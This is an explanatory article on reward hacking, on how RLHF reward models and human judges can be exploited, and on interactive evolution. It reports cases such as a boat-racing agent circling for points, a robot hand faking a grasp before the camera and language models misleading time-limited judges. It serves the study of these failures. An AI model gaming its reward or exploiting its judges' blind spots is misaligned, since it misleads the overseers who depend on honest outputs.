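# Human feedback as a check on optimisers that exploit flawed reward models

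## Optimisers, reward models and the people who judge their outputs

Reward hacking is a recurring failure in machine learning and other kinds of automated search, in which a system finds outputs that raise its score without serving the purpose behind the score. It can arise wherever an *optimiser* pursues a measurable *proxy* instead of the *true objective*, which is what the people in charge want, whether or not anyone can measure it. An optimiser is any process that searches for high-scoring outputs. Examples include reinforcement learning, in which a program shifts its behaviour towards whatever earns reward; evolutionary algorithms; and drawing a hundred samples and keeping the one with the best score.

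OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case in which the company's researchers trained a program to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, using the game's score as the reward. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course, but the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a finished race. Instead, the program stayed in an isolated lagoon, turning in a large circle and knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

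Anyone who watched this boat for a minute would have seen the problem. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented it, but reported no test of the idea. The suggestion is plausible for a boat that goes in circles, but less clearly right for a long computer program or a summary of a document the reader has not opened, where a person may approve a bad output that looks good. The question is therefore whether human feedback corrects an optimiser that exploits its score or only selects outputs that look right.

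### How comparisons become a reward

Nobody can write down a score for most of what people want from a language model, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns the score from people's judgements. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) mostly criticise the method, but they acknowledge that people recognise good behaviour more easily than they can specify it, so a learned score can leave less room for reward hacking than a hand-written one.

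*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied the steps to GPT-3, its large language model at the time. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This produced the starting *policy*, which is the model being trained, viewed as a rule for producing outputs. The contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts; a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers used these comparisons to train a *reward model*, a second network that predicts how people would rate an output. Finally, they trained the policy to score well on the reward model, using 31,000 prompts without human labels.

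The reward model takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number, r. For every pair in which a person preferred one output to the other, training lowers the quantity

loss = −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The difference between two scores thus stands for the odds that a person would choose the one output over the other. If the scores are equal, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred output leads by 2, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13, so training pushes hardest on the pairs that the model has in the wrong order.

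The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing, and the reward model has no built-in mark for "good enough". Ouyang and colleagues set zero at the average score of the contractors' own answers. The scores are also based only on the pairs of outputs that people saw. Most of those outputs came from policies that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, and for other kinds of output the score is an extrapolation. On familiar kinds of output, the predictions were about as good as one could ask, given that the contractors agreed with one another in 73% of cases. The reward models matched the choices of the contractors who had trained them 72% of the time and those of other contractors 70% of the time.

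When the policy trains against the reward model, it does not receive the bare score. The full reward for an output is

r(output) − β · log[ π(output) / π₀(output) ]

where π is the probability that the current policy gives to the output, π₀ is the probability that the starting policy gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's outputs, the logarithm is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the trained policy has moved from the policy it started as. It is zero when both give every output the same probability, and it grows as the trained policy concentrates on outputs that were once rare. An output that has become a hundred times as probable costs 4.6β.

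*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two purposes for this penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the policy near outputs on which the reward model has had some training. In an earlier OpenAI experiment, reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), a model rewarded for cheerful text without the penalty produced strings such as "easily easily easily". But the penalty measures only how far the policy has moved from its starting point, not the quality of its outputs. Ziegler and colleagues show that the policy that maximises the penalised reward multiplies each output's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty, and then rescales. A bad output therefore becomes more common, with little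 penalty, if the starting policy already produced it fairly often and the reward model overrates it.

*Best-of-n* is a simpler optimiser that leaves the policy unchanged. It draws n outputs and keeps the one that scores highest. This makes any output at most n times as probable, and Stiennon and colleagues give the exact KL divergence from the original policy as log n − (n − 1)/n. That is about 1.8 for 16 draws and about 6.6 for 2,048, the most they tried. They also found that when best-of-n and reinforcement learning reached the same average reward, people judged their summaries to be of similar quality, although reinforcement learning had moved farther from the original policy. Equal KL divergence therefore does not mean equal pressure on the reward model when the optimisers differ.

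Besides human feedback, developers train policies on evaluations by other AI models and on automatic checks such as unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that all of these share a weakness with RLHF, since each reduces a complex aim to a score that leaves something out. For instance, a check on the final answer gives a lucky guess the same score as a sound derivation.

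### Where a fault can enter

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three quantities that the phrase "human feedback" conflates. The first is the true objective, such as whether a program is correct, which expert judges without a time limit come closest to settling. The second is what human judges say in practice, usually one person working under a time limit. The third is what the reward model predicts those judges would say, and the optimiser acts only on this prediction. Errors can arise when the reward model mispredicts the judges or when the judges misjudge the true objective.

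When a reward model disagrees with the human judges, it has mispredicted their preferences. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on people's comparisons of short summaries of Reddit posts, then tested them on specially made pairs. When someone had improved a summary by making it shorter, human judges preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. That model scored a post's title above the same title printed twice in only 58.4% of cases. A doubled title is a *visible fault*, one that the judge notices with the time, skill and information available. If an optimiser began to produce doubled titles, anyone reading the output could object.

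A reward model can predict judges' ratings perfectly and still lead to bad results if those ratings don't match the true objective. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated a robotic hand's attempts to grasp an object, but saw only flat images of the three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because the raters could not tell this from a grasp at that angle. This was a *hidden fault*, one that judges miss under the conditions in which they are judging. More ratings from the same angle would only have reinforced the same mistake in the reward model.

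Judges can also notice a feature but value it differently from the people who hired them. In the summarisation experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, the trained model copied whole sentences from the source in 71% of cases for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. The hired judges preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. The researchers had told the judges to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and they suspected that some judges used copied text as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. This shortcut had some basis, since the researchers checked 30 of the model's Reddit summaries and found 26 accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained to imitate human summaries. But they had wanted a model that could condense a text, and they concluded that the judges had been measuring something else. For the later study, Stiennon and colleagues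 trained their judges much more closely, and the judges agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more than the 73% agreement among the researchers themselves.

Instructions alone can create such a gap. Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because those were what the researchers really cared about. Human judgements therefore depend partly on what the judges are asked. They are always expressions of approval, meaning a person's verdict that an output is acceptable, which is different from the output being good.

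Wen and colleagues conclude that an optimiser that exploits only the reward model does limited harm, since people who recognise its bad outputs can reject them. Exploiting the judges is harder because the policy has no direct access to their verdicts. But a reward model fitted to those verdicts inherits the judges' weaknesses, so a trick that works on the model may also work on the judges. Wen and colleagues' experiments with time-limited judges support this.

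*Reward hacking* covers any rise in the proxy score that does not serve the true objective, whichever gap allows it. *Overoptimisation* is narrower and refers to the stage when the proxy score still rises while the true objective falls. A policy may learn a few tricks that raise only the proxy score and still improve overall, so reward hacking can begin well before overoptimisation. *Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's book on RLHF, distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy can still score very well on new prompts, but the reward model's score no longer tracks the true objective. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general principle that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

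### Four positions for a person

The errors a human judgment can correct depend on how the judgment is used. A *rater* provides labels that train the reward model. Each label changes the scores of many outputs the rater will never see, so raters have wide influence and their mistakes spread just as widely. But they have no control over the training run itself. In one run by Ziegler and colleagues, a bug reversed the sign of the reward. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy learned to produce only such text, even from innocent prompts. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They later said that a mechanism like the cord on Toyota's production lines, which any worker can pull to stop the line, could have prevented it.

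*Interactive evolution* is an evolutionary algorithm in which a person, the *selector*, chooses which candidates breed. These choices replace the computed fitness score. No reward model is used to predict what the selector will like, so prediction errors cannot arise, but the search still follows whatever the selector likes.

A *gatekeeper* rejects finished outputs that have visible faults, but lets hidden faults through. Rejecting an output does not change the policy, which can produce the same fault again. If developers train on the rejections, the gatekeeper also becomes a rater.

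An *auditor* gives a *held-out judgement*, one whose result is never used to train or select the thing judged. This separation is hard to maintain. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of people whose labels had trained it, since a good result might show only that the model had learned the quirks of the labelling process. Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors both label training data and evaluate the models, but they also hired a separate group who had produced no training data. This group preferred the new models to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original contractors. That is decent evidence that the models had not merely fitted the tastes of 40 particular people. It is weaker evidence against hidden faults, because the new judges came from the same suppliers and could easily have missed the same things.

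People also move between positions, sometimes without meaning to. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how, over several releases, the company's models came to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures in more and more of their metaphors. One source was a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score outputs with creature words above outputs for the same task without them. A single goblin is harmless, even charming, so a rater who compares two answers has little reason to mark it down. The problem was how often the creatures appeared, which was visible only across many conversations. Users who complained of the model's odd manner in November 2025 and staff who noticed the creatures were in effect auditors, because nothing they said had yet affected the training. Once OpenAI found the cause, it removed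 the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, and from then on a low count of goblins was something the company had trained for. GPT-5.5 had started training before that discovery, and employees saw the goblins again when they began testing it.

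## What choosing and rejecting do to a set of candidates

Suppose a program produces a batch of candidate answers, of which 50% are good, 30% have visible faults and 20% have hidden faults. A judge approves 90% of the good candidates, 5% of the visibly faulty ones and 80% of those with hidden faults. The numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any process that keeps what a judge approves. A small change in one of these numbers makes selection harmful instead of helpful.

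### One round of rejection, and many

Out of 1,000 candidates, the judge approves 450 good ones, 15 with visible faults and 160 with hidden faults. Good candidates make up 72% of the 625 approved. Nearly all of the gain comes from removing candidates with visible faults, which fall from 30% of the original batch to 2.4% of those approved. Candidates with hidden faults rise from 20% to 25.6%, because the judge rejects a larger share of the other candidates.

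Drawing more candidates doesn't lift the figure of 72%. Imagine a gatekeeper who draws n candidates, has the judge look at each, and releases one of the approved ones at random. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance that this procedure releases a good candidate:

P(good) = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^n)

where s is the chance that the judge approves a candidate, and a is the chance that a candidate is good and the judge approves it. Here a is 0.45 and s is 0.625. The result is 45% with one candidate and 71% with four, and it never exceeds a/s, which is 72%. The second factor is only the chance that something gets through.

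Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, describe this ceiling for language models that write one program after another until one passes a set of unit tests. They gave each model one point for a correct program and took points away for a wrong program that passed. Even with free computing time, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for a weak model facing a large penalty it could be zero. A long run of failures usually means the problem is hard for the model, so the program that finally passes is more likely to be wrong.

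Breeding works differently, because the approved candidates become the parents of the next batch and the judge then looks at their offspring. Assume that offspring are always of the same kind as their parents. Each round then multiplies the share of every kind by its approval rate and rescales the total to 100%, so that

share after t rounds ∝ starting share × (approval rate)^t

The example starts with 0.4 hidden faults for every good candidate, and each round multiplies that ratio by 0.8/0.9. After ten rounds the ratio has fallen to 0.12, and 89% of the batch is good.

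If the judge approves 95% of hidden faults instead of 80%, perhaps because they come with a confident explanation, the ratio of hidden faults to good candidates grows by a factor of 0.95/0.9 each round. The table gives the percentage of good candidates in both cases, and when the judge approves hidden faults as often as good work.

| Rounds of breeding | Judge approves 80% of hidden faults | Judge approves 90% | Judge approves 95% |
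|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 72 | 70 | 69 |
| 2 | 76 | 71 | 69 |
| 10 | 89 | 71 | 59 |
| 20 | 96 | 71 | 46 |
| 50 | over 99 | 71 | 14 |

The columns look much alike for the first two rounds because the judge is mostly removing visible faults. Someone who carefully checked only those rounds could correctly find a large improvement and still be badly wrong about the next forty-eight.

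The judge's approval rate rises in every round, including those in which the share of good candidates falls, so it cannot be used to detect that fall. In the last column, the judge approves 66% of the first batch, 91% of the third and 94% of the batch produced after fifty rounds. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves a result of the same form for image generators that developers retrain on users' favourite pictures. The average of e^r, where r is the reward behind the users' choices, rises at each retraining by at least an amount proportional to its variance. Eventually the generator produces only pictures with the highest reward its first version could reach. If users choose among very many pictures at a time, t rounds of retraining have the same effect as RLHF with a penalty weight β of 1/t,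 so ten rounds are equivalent to RLHF with β at 0.1, even though nobody has trained a reward model.

### The approval-rate condition

Repeated selection corrects a set of candidates only while good ones win approval more often than every kind of bad one, not just more often than the average bad one.

A simpler version of the condition appears in Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, who study reinforcement learning from unreliable verdicts of pass or fail. Their model concerns GRPO, a method that draws several outputs for the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. Let J be the approval rate of good outputs minus the false positive rate, which is the share of bad outputs that the judge approves. If p is the share of bad outputs, it changes at the rate

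dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the size of the training steps and σ is the spread of the verdicts. Everything except J is positive, so J alone sets the direction. When J is above zero, bad outputs die out, and errors in the verdicts only slow the process: at J = 0.5 it takes about twice as many steps as with perfect verdicts. When J is below zero, bad outputs take over. Rad and colleagues tested this by training a small language model to write Python programs while deliberately corrupting the verdicts. Accuracy on problems kept out of training rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

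That is encouraging for human feedback, since even a fairly poor judge does better than chance. But the equation uses a single false positive rate for all bad outputs, and selection changes the mix of bad outputs. In the example with a 95% approval rate for hidden faults, the judge at first approves 41% of all bad candidates, so J is 0.49. After one round, visible faults are almost gone, 93% of the bad candidates have hidden faults, and J is 0.02. After two rounds J is −0.05, although the judge's standards have not changed, and each further round makes the batch worse. Rad and colleagues allow for error rates that drift during training, but say that their equation then gives only the direction at each moment. J measured at the start of training is therefore weak evidence of how training will end.

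Fresh material can halt the decline. Suppose that half of each new batch comes from the approved parents and the other half from the original source, with its 50% good candidates. In the 95% case, the good share then settles at about 59%, whereas without fresh material it heads towards zero. However, the source also keeps supplying visible faults, which level off at about 15% of each batch. Ferbach and colleagues saw a similar effect with small pictures of ten kinds of object, using an image classifier's confidence as the reward in place of human choosers. Although this reward did not explicitly favour any kind of object, retraining only on the chosen pictures made the ten kinds increasingly unequal in number, presumably because its confidence was higher for some kinds than for others. Mixing in real pictures kept the proportions roughly even, and the average reward still rose.

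The analysis so far assumes that the judge's tastes stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models users whose tastes drift towards what they have been seeing. In this model, training only on users' favourites amplifies a small initial advantage until one output dominates, and which output wins can depend on the starting point. With a large enough share of reference data, training reaches the same stable outcome from any starting point. Drifting tastes matter for the approval-rate condition because a fault can become more acceptable simply by becoming common.

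### When good candidates are rare

The first example started with as many good candidates as bad. On a hard task, the batch might contain 1% good candidates, 9% with hidden faults and 90% with visible ones. With the original approval rates of 90%, 80% and 5%, the judge approves 90 good candidates, 720 with hidden faults and 450 with visible faults out of every 10,000. Only about 7% of the 1,260 approved candidates are good.

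The judge is as discerning as before, and one round of rejection has multiplied the share of good candidates by seven, but a user who trusts the judge's approval will be wrong thirteen times out of fourteen.

Visible faults matter here too, because candidates that have them make up over a third of those the judge approves. The judge approves only 5% of these candidates, but there are very many of them. For half of the approved candidates to be good, the judge would have to approve fewer than 1% of all the bad ones. Breeding helps if the original approval rates hold, since the judge still approves good candidates at the highest rate, but it takes longer. About 27% of the batch is good after ten rounds, and good candidates outnumber those with hidden faults only after nineteen rounds.

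Scarcity also gets worse as a search succeeds. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, model an AI system that generates candidate discoveries, keeps those that a checker accepts, and retrains on them. The easy discoveries come first, so genuine new ones make up a shrinking part of each batch. If the checker accepts a fraction r of genuine new finds and a fraction δ of invalid candidates, genuine finds enter the collection faster than invalid ones only while, roughly,

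δ < r · (share of genuine new finds) / (share of invalid candidates)

If r is 0.9 and 10% of candidates are invalid throughout, the checker can safely accept up to 45% of the invalid ones while 5% of candidates are genuine new finds. Once new finds fall to 0.1%, that limit drops to 0.9%. A false positive rate that was safe early on therefore becomes unsafe even though the checker has not changed, which Avestimehr and colleagues call the contamination trap.

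The same effect helps explain two findings that seem to conflict. Stroebl and colleagues found that a program that passes the unit tests is more likely to be wrong if a weaker model wrote it. Iyengar found that a wrong program is more likely to pass if a stronger model wrote it. Both can be true because the weaker model writes so few correct programs that wrong ones make up a larger share of its passing programs, even though each wrong one is less likely to pass.

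### Errors that judges share

Nine more rounds of breeding after the first raised the good share from 72% to 89%, because each round gave the judge another one-in-five chance of catching a hidden fault. This assumes that the judge's errors are independent from round to round. If the judge instead always misses the same four-fifths of hidden faults, always catches the rest, and is just as consistent about everything else, the average approval rates are the same and the first round still leaves 72% good. But the judge will always approve the types of candidate that remain, so the good share stays at 72% after nine more rounds.

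Suppose three judges look at each candidate in the original batch and make independent errors. If the panel goes by majority, it approves 97% of good candidates but also 90% of hidden faults. The good share among approved candidates is then 73%, barely better than with one judge, because each judge is likely to approve a hidden fault and majority voting makes approval even more likely. If the panel requires unanimity, the good share rises to 78%, but the panel also rejects more than a quarter of the good candidates. If the three judges share exactly the same blind spots, both rules give 72%, the same as with one judge.

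Iyengar measured how far errors overlap among eight language models acting as judges. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six judges. Replacing one verdict with the majority of nine, each from a randomly chosen judge, was useless there, raising acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right answers only from 93.1% to 95.5%. On GPQA, a set of science questions, the extra verdicts cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and added up to 4.8 percentage points to the share of tasks solved. People's errors may overlap more or less than language models' do, but a second opinion still helps only to the extent that the second judge fails on different outputs.

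This is why a gatekeeper adds little after training on a reward model whose errors come from similar people. Suppose training leaves outputs that are 72% good, 25.6% hidden faults and 2.4% visible faults, as after the first round above. A gatekeeper with the raters' exact blind spots approves everything, so the share of good outputs stays at 72%. One with the same approval rates but independent errors raises it to 76%. One with better tools, who approves only 20% of the hidden faults, raises it to 93%.

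An ordinary person checking the final outputs is a real safeguard against the reward model's mispredictions of its raters, such as a summarisation model overrating doubled titles, but a poor one against errors that the model copied from similar people. If training on a misprediction has left outputs that are 30% good, 60% visibly faulty and 10% faulty in hidden ways, a checker no better than the original raters raises the good share to 71%. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that alternately updating the policy and its evaluator can make matters worse by leading the two to settle on shared blind spots. This is more plausible where the new labels come from the same kind of judge under the same conditions.

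### Picking the highest score

A reward model gives each output a score instead of a verdict, and best-of-n keeps the output at the top. To see what this does, write

score = value + error

where value is how good the output really is. Let value and error both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, independently of each other. On average, half of any output's score is then value and half is luck. The best of 16 outputs has an average score of 2.5 and an average value of 1.25; for the best of 1,000 the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. The score overstates the value more and more, yet the value keeps rising. Even if the errors are three times as widely spread as the values, the best of 1,000 has an average value of about 1.0, well above the average output.

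Selection still works here because, when value and error are normally distributed, a high score is far more likely to come from a moderately high value and a moderate error than from a huge error alone. A score of 4 made of a value of 2 and an error of 2 is about 55 times as probable as one made of a value of 0 and an error of 4. Normal distributions are *light-tailed*. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the chance of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential curve, so extreme values are less rare. If errors are heavy-tailed, an extremely high score most likely comes from a single huge error.

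In an invented example, values are normally distributed as before and most scores are accurate, but one output in 1,000, whatever its quality, contains an odd phrase to which the reward model gives a bonus of 100 to 1,000 points. The highest-scoring of 10 outputs has an average value of 1.5, and the highest-scoring of 100 has an average of 2.3. With 1,000 outputs, there is a 63% chance that one with the phrase scores highest, and the average value drops to 1.2. With 5,000, the average is close to 0, the same as picking at random.

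*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if errors are independent of value and have sufficiently heavier tails, the expected value of outputs above a score threshold falls back to the average for all outputs as the threshold rises. If the errors are independent and their tails are light enough, and value has no upper limit, the expected value grows without limit. A KL penalty does not solve the problem when errors are heavy-tailed. A policy can behave exactly like the original almost all of the time but very occasionally produce an output with an enormous score, which can raise its average reward by any amount while barely increasing the KL divergence.

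To see which case applies to real reward models, Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, scoring tens of thousands of texts and also searching directly for strings with unusually high scores. The scores looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous result on random text. That would be reassuring if errors were also independent of value, but they think independence probably fails in practice. Experiments on learned reward models have found that value falls under strong optimisation. Independent light-tailed errors would not produce that fall, and Kwa and colleagues favour dependence as the explanation.

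They also show that high scores can mislead even if the error depends only slightly on an output's value. Suppose the error is zero for very good and very bad outputs, but has a standard deviation of 2 for outputs whose value lies between −1 and 1. The errors average zero at every level of value, so in one sense the score is fair. But an output that scores 6 is almost always a middling one with a large positive error, because outputs with a value of 6 are much rarer than middling outputs with errors that large. Human judges may well err in this way, reliably recognising excellent and terrible work but guessing about the rest.

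Whether taking the top-scoring output beats choosing at random among approved outputs depends on how good the highest-scoring outputs are. Iyengar compared the two methods, using a score that combines many automatic checkers. On MATH-500, the top-scoring answer was right 86–93% of the time, against about 81% for selection by the language-model judges. On GPQA, it was right only about 43% of the time, which was worse than relying on a single verdict.

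### The sceptic's argument, premise by premise

A sceptic about human feedback can now put the case as follows:

1. Selection increases whatever wins approval, whether or not it is good.
2. Some bad outputs win approval.
3. The optimiser can reach those outputs.
4. Those outputs win approval at least as often as good ones.

If all four hold, repeated selection won't remove the bad outputs. If bad outputs also win approval strictly more often than good ones, they will eventually make up nearly all of the set. If the two win approval equally often, the damage is limited, and the good share in the table above levels off at 71%.

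Few people dispute that selection follows approval, but some object that approval is seldom the only influence. Developers also penalise movement away from the starting policy, mix in other data, run automatic tests and stop after a finite number of steps. In the example, adding fresh candidates was enough to hold the share of good ones at 59%. To measure how much approval matters in a real system, developers could train two policies that differ only in the weight given to human approval, then have experts compare them, keeping those judgements out of training.

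Some checks never approve a bad output. Stroebl and colleagues give the example of a proof checker, which accepts only correct proofs. Few tasks have such a check, so for other tasks anyone who objects to the second premise has to argue that careful judges approve too few bad outputs to matter. How few is few enough depends on how rare good candidates are. If only 1% of candidates are good and judges approve 1% of the bad ones, about half of the approved outputs will be bad even if judges approve every good one. The direct way to measure this false positive rate is to plant outputs with known faults among those that judges see and count how many they approve.

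The sceptic's case is easiest to overstate when it comes to whether training can reach a given fault. In the model of Rad and colleagues, training only shifts probability among outputs that the policy already produces, so a fault that starts at zero probability stays there. Other faults are possible but too far from the starting policy. A policy that used the best string from the search by Kwa and colleagues just 1% of the time would gain 0.026 in reward but add about 13 to the KL divergence, so any normal penalty would far outweigh the gain. But ordinary hidden faults, such as a plausible wrong answer, are common in the starting policy and need no search. Evolution can also create new faults by mutation. Experts could settle much of this by examining a large sample of outputs before training and further samples during it, to see which faults were there from the start and which have become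 more common.

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. People can sometimes approve bad work without preferring it. The judge in the example approved 80% of hidden faults and 90% of good work, and breeding removed nearly all of the faults. The sceptic can answer that one exception is enough, because selection will favour any kind of hidden fault that wins approval more often than good work, even if nobody is looking for it. If there are 100 kinds of hidden fault and each has an independent 2% chance of being such an exception, the chance of at least one exception is 87%.

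A rare fault can take many rounds to overtake good work. Suppose candidates with the fault start as 0.1% of the batch and judges approve them 95% of the time, while good candidates start at 50% and are approved 90% of the time. The faulty candidates need about 115 rounds to overtake the good ones. If the task is so hard that judges approve only 60% of good work, they need 14. The sceptic's argument is therefore strongest when optimisation runs for many rounds on tasks where people struggle to recognise good work, and weak when it runs for a few rounds on tasks where they recognise it easily.

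Overall accuracy doesn't show whether repeated selection by a judge will leave mostly good candidates or mostly faulty ones. In the first batch, a judge who approves 80% of hidden faults is right about 77.5% of candidates, and one who approves 95% is right about 74.5%. Those accuracy figures would look similar in a report on labelling quality, but after fifty rounds the first judge's batch is almost entirely good and the second's is 86% faulty. Telling such judges apart requires separate approval rates for good work and for each kind of fault. Experts need to sort the candidates into these categories, and the rates need to be measured again as the outputs change.

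## Interactive evolution, where people pick the parents

In 1986 the biologist Richard Dawkins published a computer program that bred *biomorphs*, branching figures drawn from a short list of numbers that set such things as how often the lines forked and at what angle. The program displayed a group of figures, the user chose which ones would reproduce, and the next group consisted of slightly altered copies. By repeating this, users could easily produce a wide variety of insect-like shapes. Takagi's 2002 survey of about 250 papers, *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, dates the field from Dawkins's program.

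With no reward model to exploit, a run can go wrong only through the user's choices or the candidates on offer.

### From one grid of pictures to the next

Sims (1991), in *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics*, bred pictures from formulas. Each formula takes the position of a point and returns its colour. A run goes like this:

1. The computer makes up simple random formulas and displays their pictures in a grid, usually 20 to 40 at a time.
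2. The user picks the one or two pictures that appeal most.
3. The computer copies the chosen formula many times with random changes. A number may shift, a cosine may replace an absolute value, or part of the formula may disappear or grow into something longer.
4. If the user picked two pictures, the computer also mixes their formulas, for instance by replacing a random piece of one with a random piece of the other.
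5. The computer displays the new pictures, and the user picks again.

Sims also bred three-dimensional plants from lists of 21 numbers. In each copy, every number had about a 20% chance of changing by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, a much higher mutation rate than in nature. An acceptable plant typically took 5 to 20 generations, and an interesting picture often took 10 to 40. Users generally stopped trying to understand why a formula gave the picture it did.

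Some users may have a goal in mind and pick whatever comes closest to it, while others may pick whatever looks interesting. Users in the second group have no fixed objective when the search begins, so it makes little sense to ask afterwards whether the search strayed from it.

### Why the runs are short

*Visualization of EC Landscape to Accelerate EC Conversion and Evaluation of its Effect* (Boschetti and Takagi, 2001) puts the usual limit at 10 to 20 candidates per generation and 10 to 20 generations, so one user judges between 100 and 400 candidates. Sims writes that evolutionary algorithms that compute their own scores normally use 100 to 1,000 or more candidates per generation. Takagi explains that the number of candidates is limited because pictures have to fit on one screen, while sounds and films play one after another and the user has to remember the earlier ones. Fatigue limits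 the number of generations.

Music is especially slow to rate. *Life with GenJam* (Biles, 1999) describes a program that improvises jazz solos and learns from a listener. GenJam stores 64 one-bar melodies and 48 four-bar phrases. While a solo plays, the listener types "g" for good or "b" for bad, and each keystroke adds or subtracts a point for the current bar and phrase, with a short delay to allow for reaction time. To breed the next generation, GenJam draws four melodies at random, crosses the two with the most points and replaces the other two with their offspring. It repeats this until half of the melodies are new. Biles found that even professional music teachers struggled to keep rating while the music played. *GenJam Populi* (Biles and Eign) proposed having several people rate at the same time, which yields more opinions about each bar but doesn't shorten the time it takes to play.

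With so few candidates, selection has to be strict. Picking one picture out of 20 is best-of-n with n at 20 and the user's taste as the score. The whole next generation then inherits from that one parent, including any traits the user couldn't see. Suppose that 4 of 20 designs have an inheritable fault that doesn't affect their appearance. The user has a 20% chance of picking a faulty parent, which would make all 20 of the next designs faulty. In a large population with many parents, about a fifth of the next generation would have the fault, and a later test could still remove those designs. If the fault instead made a design one and a half times as likely to be picked, the chance of picking a faulty parent in the first round would rise to 27%.

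But a short run also gives rare faults little chance to appear. If every candidate were a fresh random draw, a fault that affects one in 1,000 would have only a 33% chance of turning up among 400 candidates, but would almost certainly turn up among 25,000. Stopping early also limits the damage from a mild bias, because the bias needs dozens of rounds to ruin a batch and most users would stop long before then.

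People can also select only for differences they notice, which is one reason interactive systems use large mutations. Takagi observes that candidates count as equal if the user can't tell them apart, so the search settles on a region of acceptable results instead of a single best one. This makes it hard to reach exploits that depend on very fine adjustment, but also useful designs that depend on it, such as the best possible aircraft wing.

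Inconsistent ratings seem to do less harm than one might expect. Some of GenJam's listeners typed feedback on every beat and others only once every several bars, but they tended to report that each generation was better than the last. Takagi cites simulations in which normal variation in people's ratings hardly affected the search. Both findings fit the approval-rate condition, since random errors slow selection but do not reverse it. The listeners' reports are weaker evidence that the solos improved, because the listeners had just trained the program themselves. A better test would be to play early and late solos to new listeners in random order.

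### When people's liking is the goal

For a decorative picture, the user's approval is nearly the same as the true objective, so graphic art and animation were the most common uses in Takagi's survey, with 42 papers. The same can be true of a medical device such as a hearing aid. Conventional fitting begins with measurements of how well the wearer hears pure tones and bands of noise. In the interactive version, the wearer listens to everyday sounds, such as speech in a noisy room, and rates different settings while the computer breeds new ones. Takagi argues that only the wearer can tell how well the aid works for that person. Users rated the results above those of a conventional method that compensates for lost loudness. The most comfortable setting may still not be the one that makes speech easiest to understand, so it would be worth testing how many words the wearer recognises with each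 setting.

Takagi also describes work in which users bred filters to restore distorted speech. Both the users who had done the rating and other listeners found the restored speech significantly better than the distorted version. The other listeners' held-out judgements matter here because restored speech is supposed to sound good to listeners in general.

Occasional mistaken approvals may also do less harm in appearance tasks. In *GenJam in Perspective* (2000), Biles conjectures that acceptable solutions are more common in art than in typical optimisation problems, which may have only a handful of best answers. GenJam's design makes acceptable solutions even more likely by choosing notes only from scales that fit the chord being played, so even an untrained soloist cannot play a theoretically wrong note.

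Yet a listener can like every part of a solo and dislike the whole. GenJam's listeners rate bars and phrases as they hear them, and a popular bar can spread through the population until the solo consists of little else. In the conference tutorial *Evolutionary Music*, Biles (2004) calls this "the lick that ate my solo", a lick being a short melodic figure. As with OpenAI's goblins, the problem is how often the same thing appears. GenJam therefore uses mutations to reduce repetition, including one that replaces the most common bar in a phrase. The listener's ratings alone would not have reduced it, because they don't indicate how many copies of a good bar are enough.

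### When a design has to work as well as please

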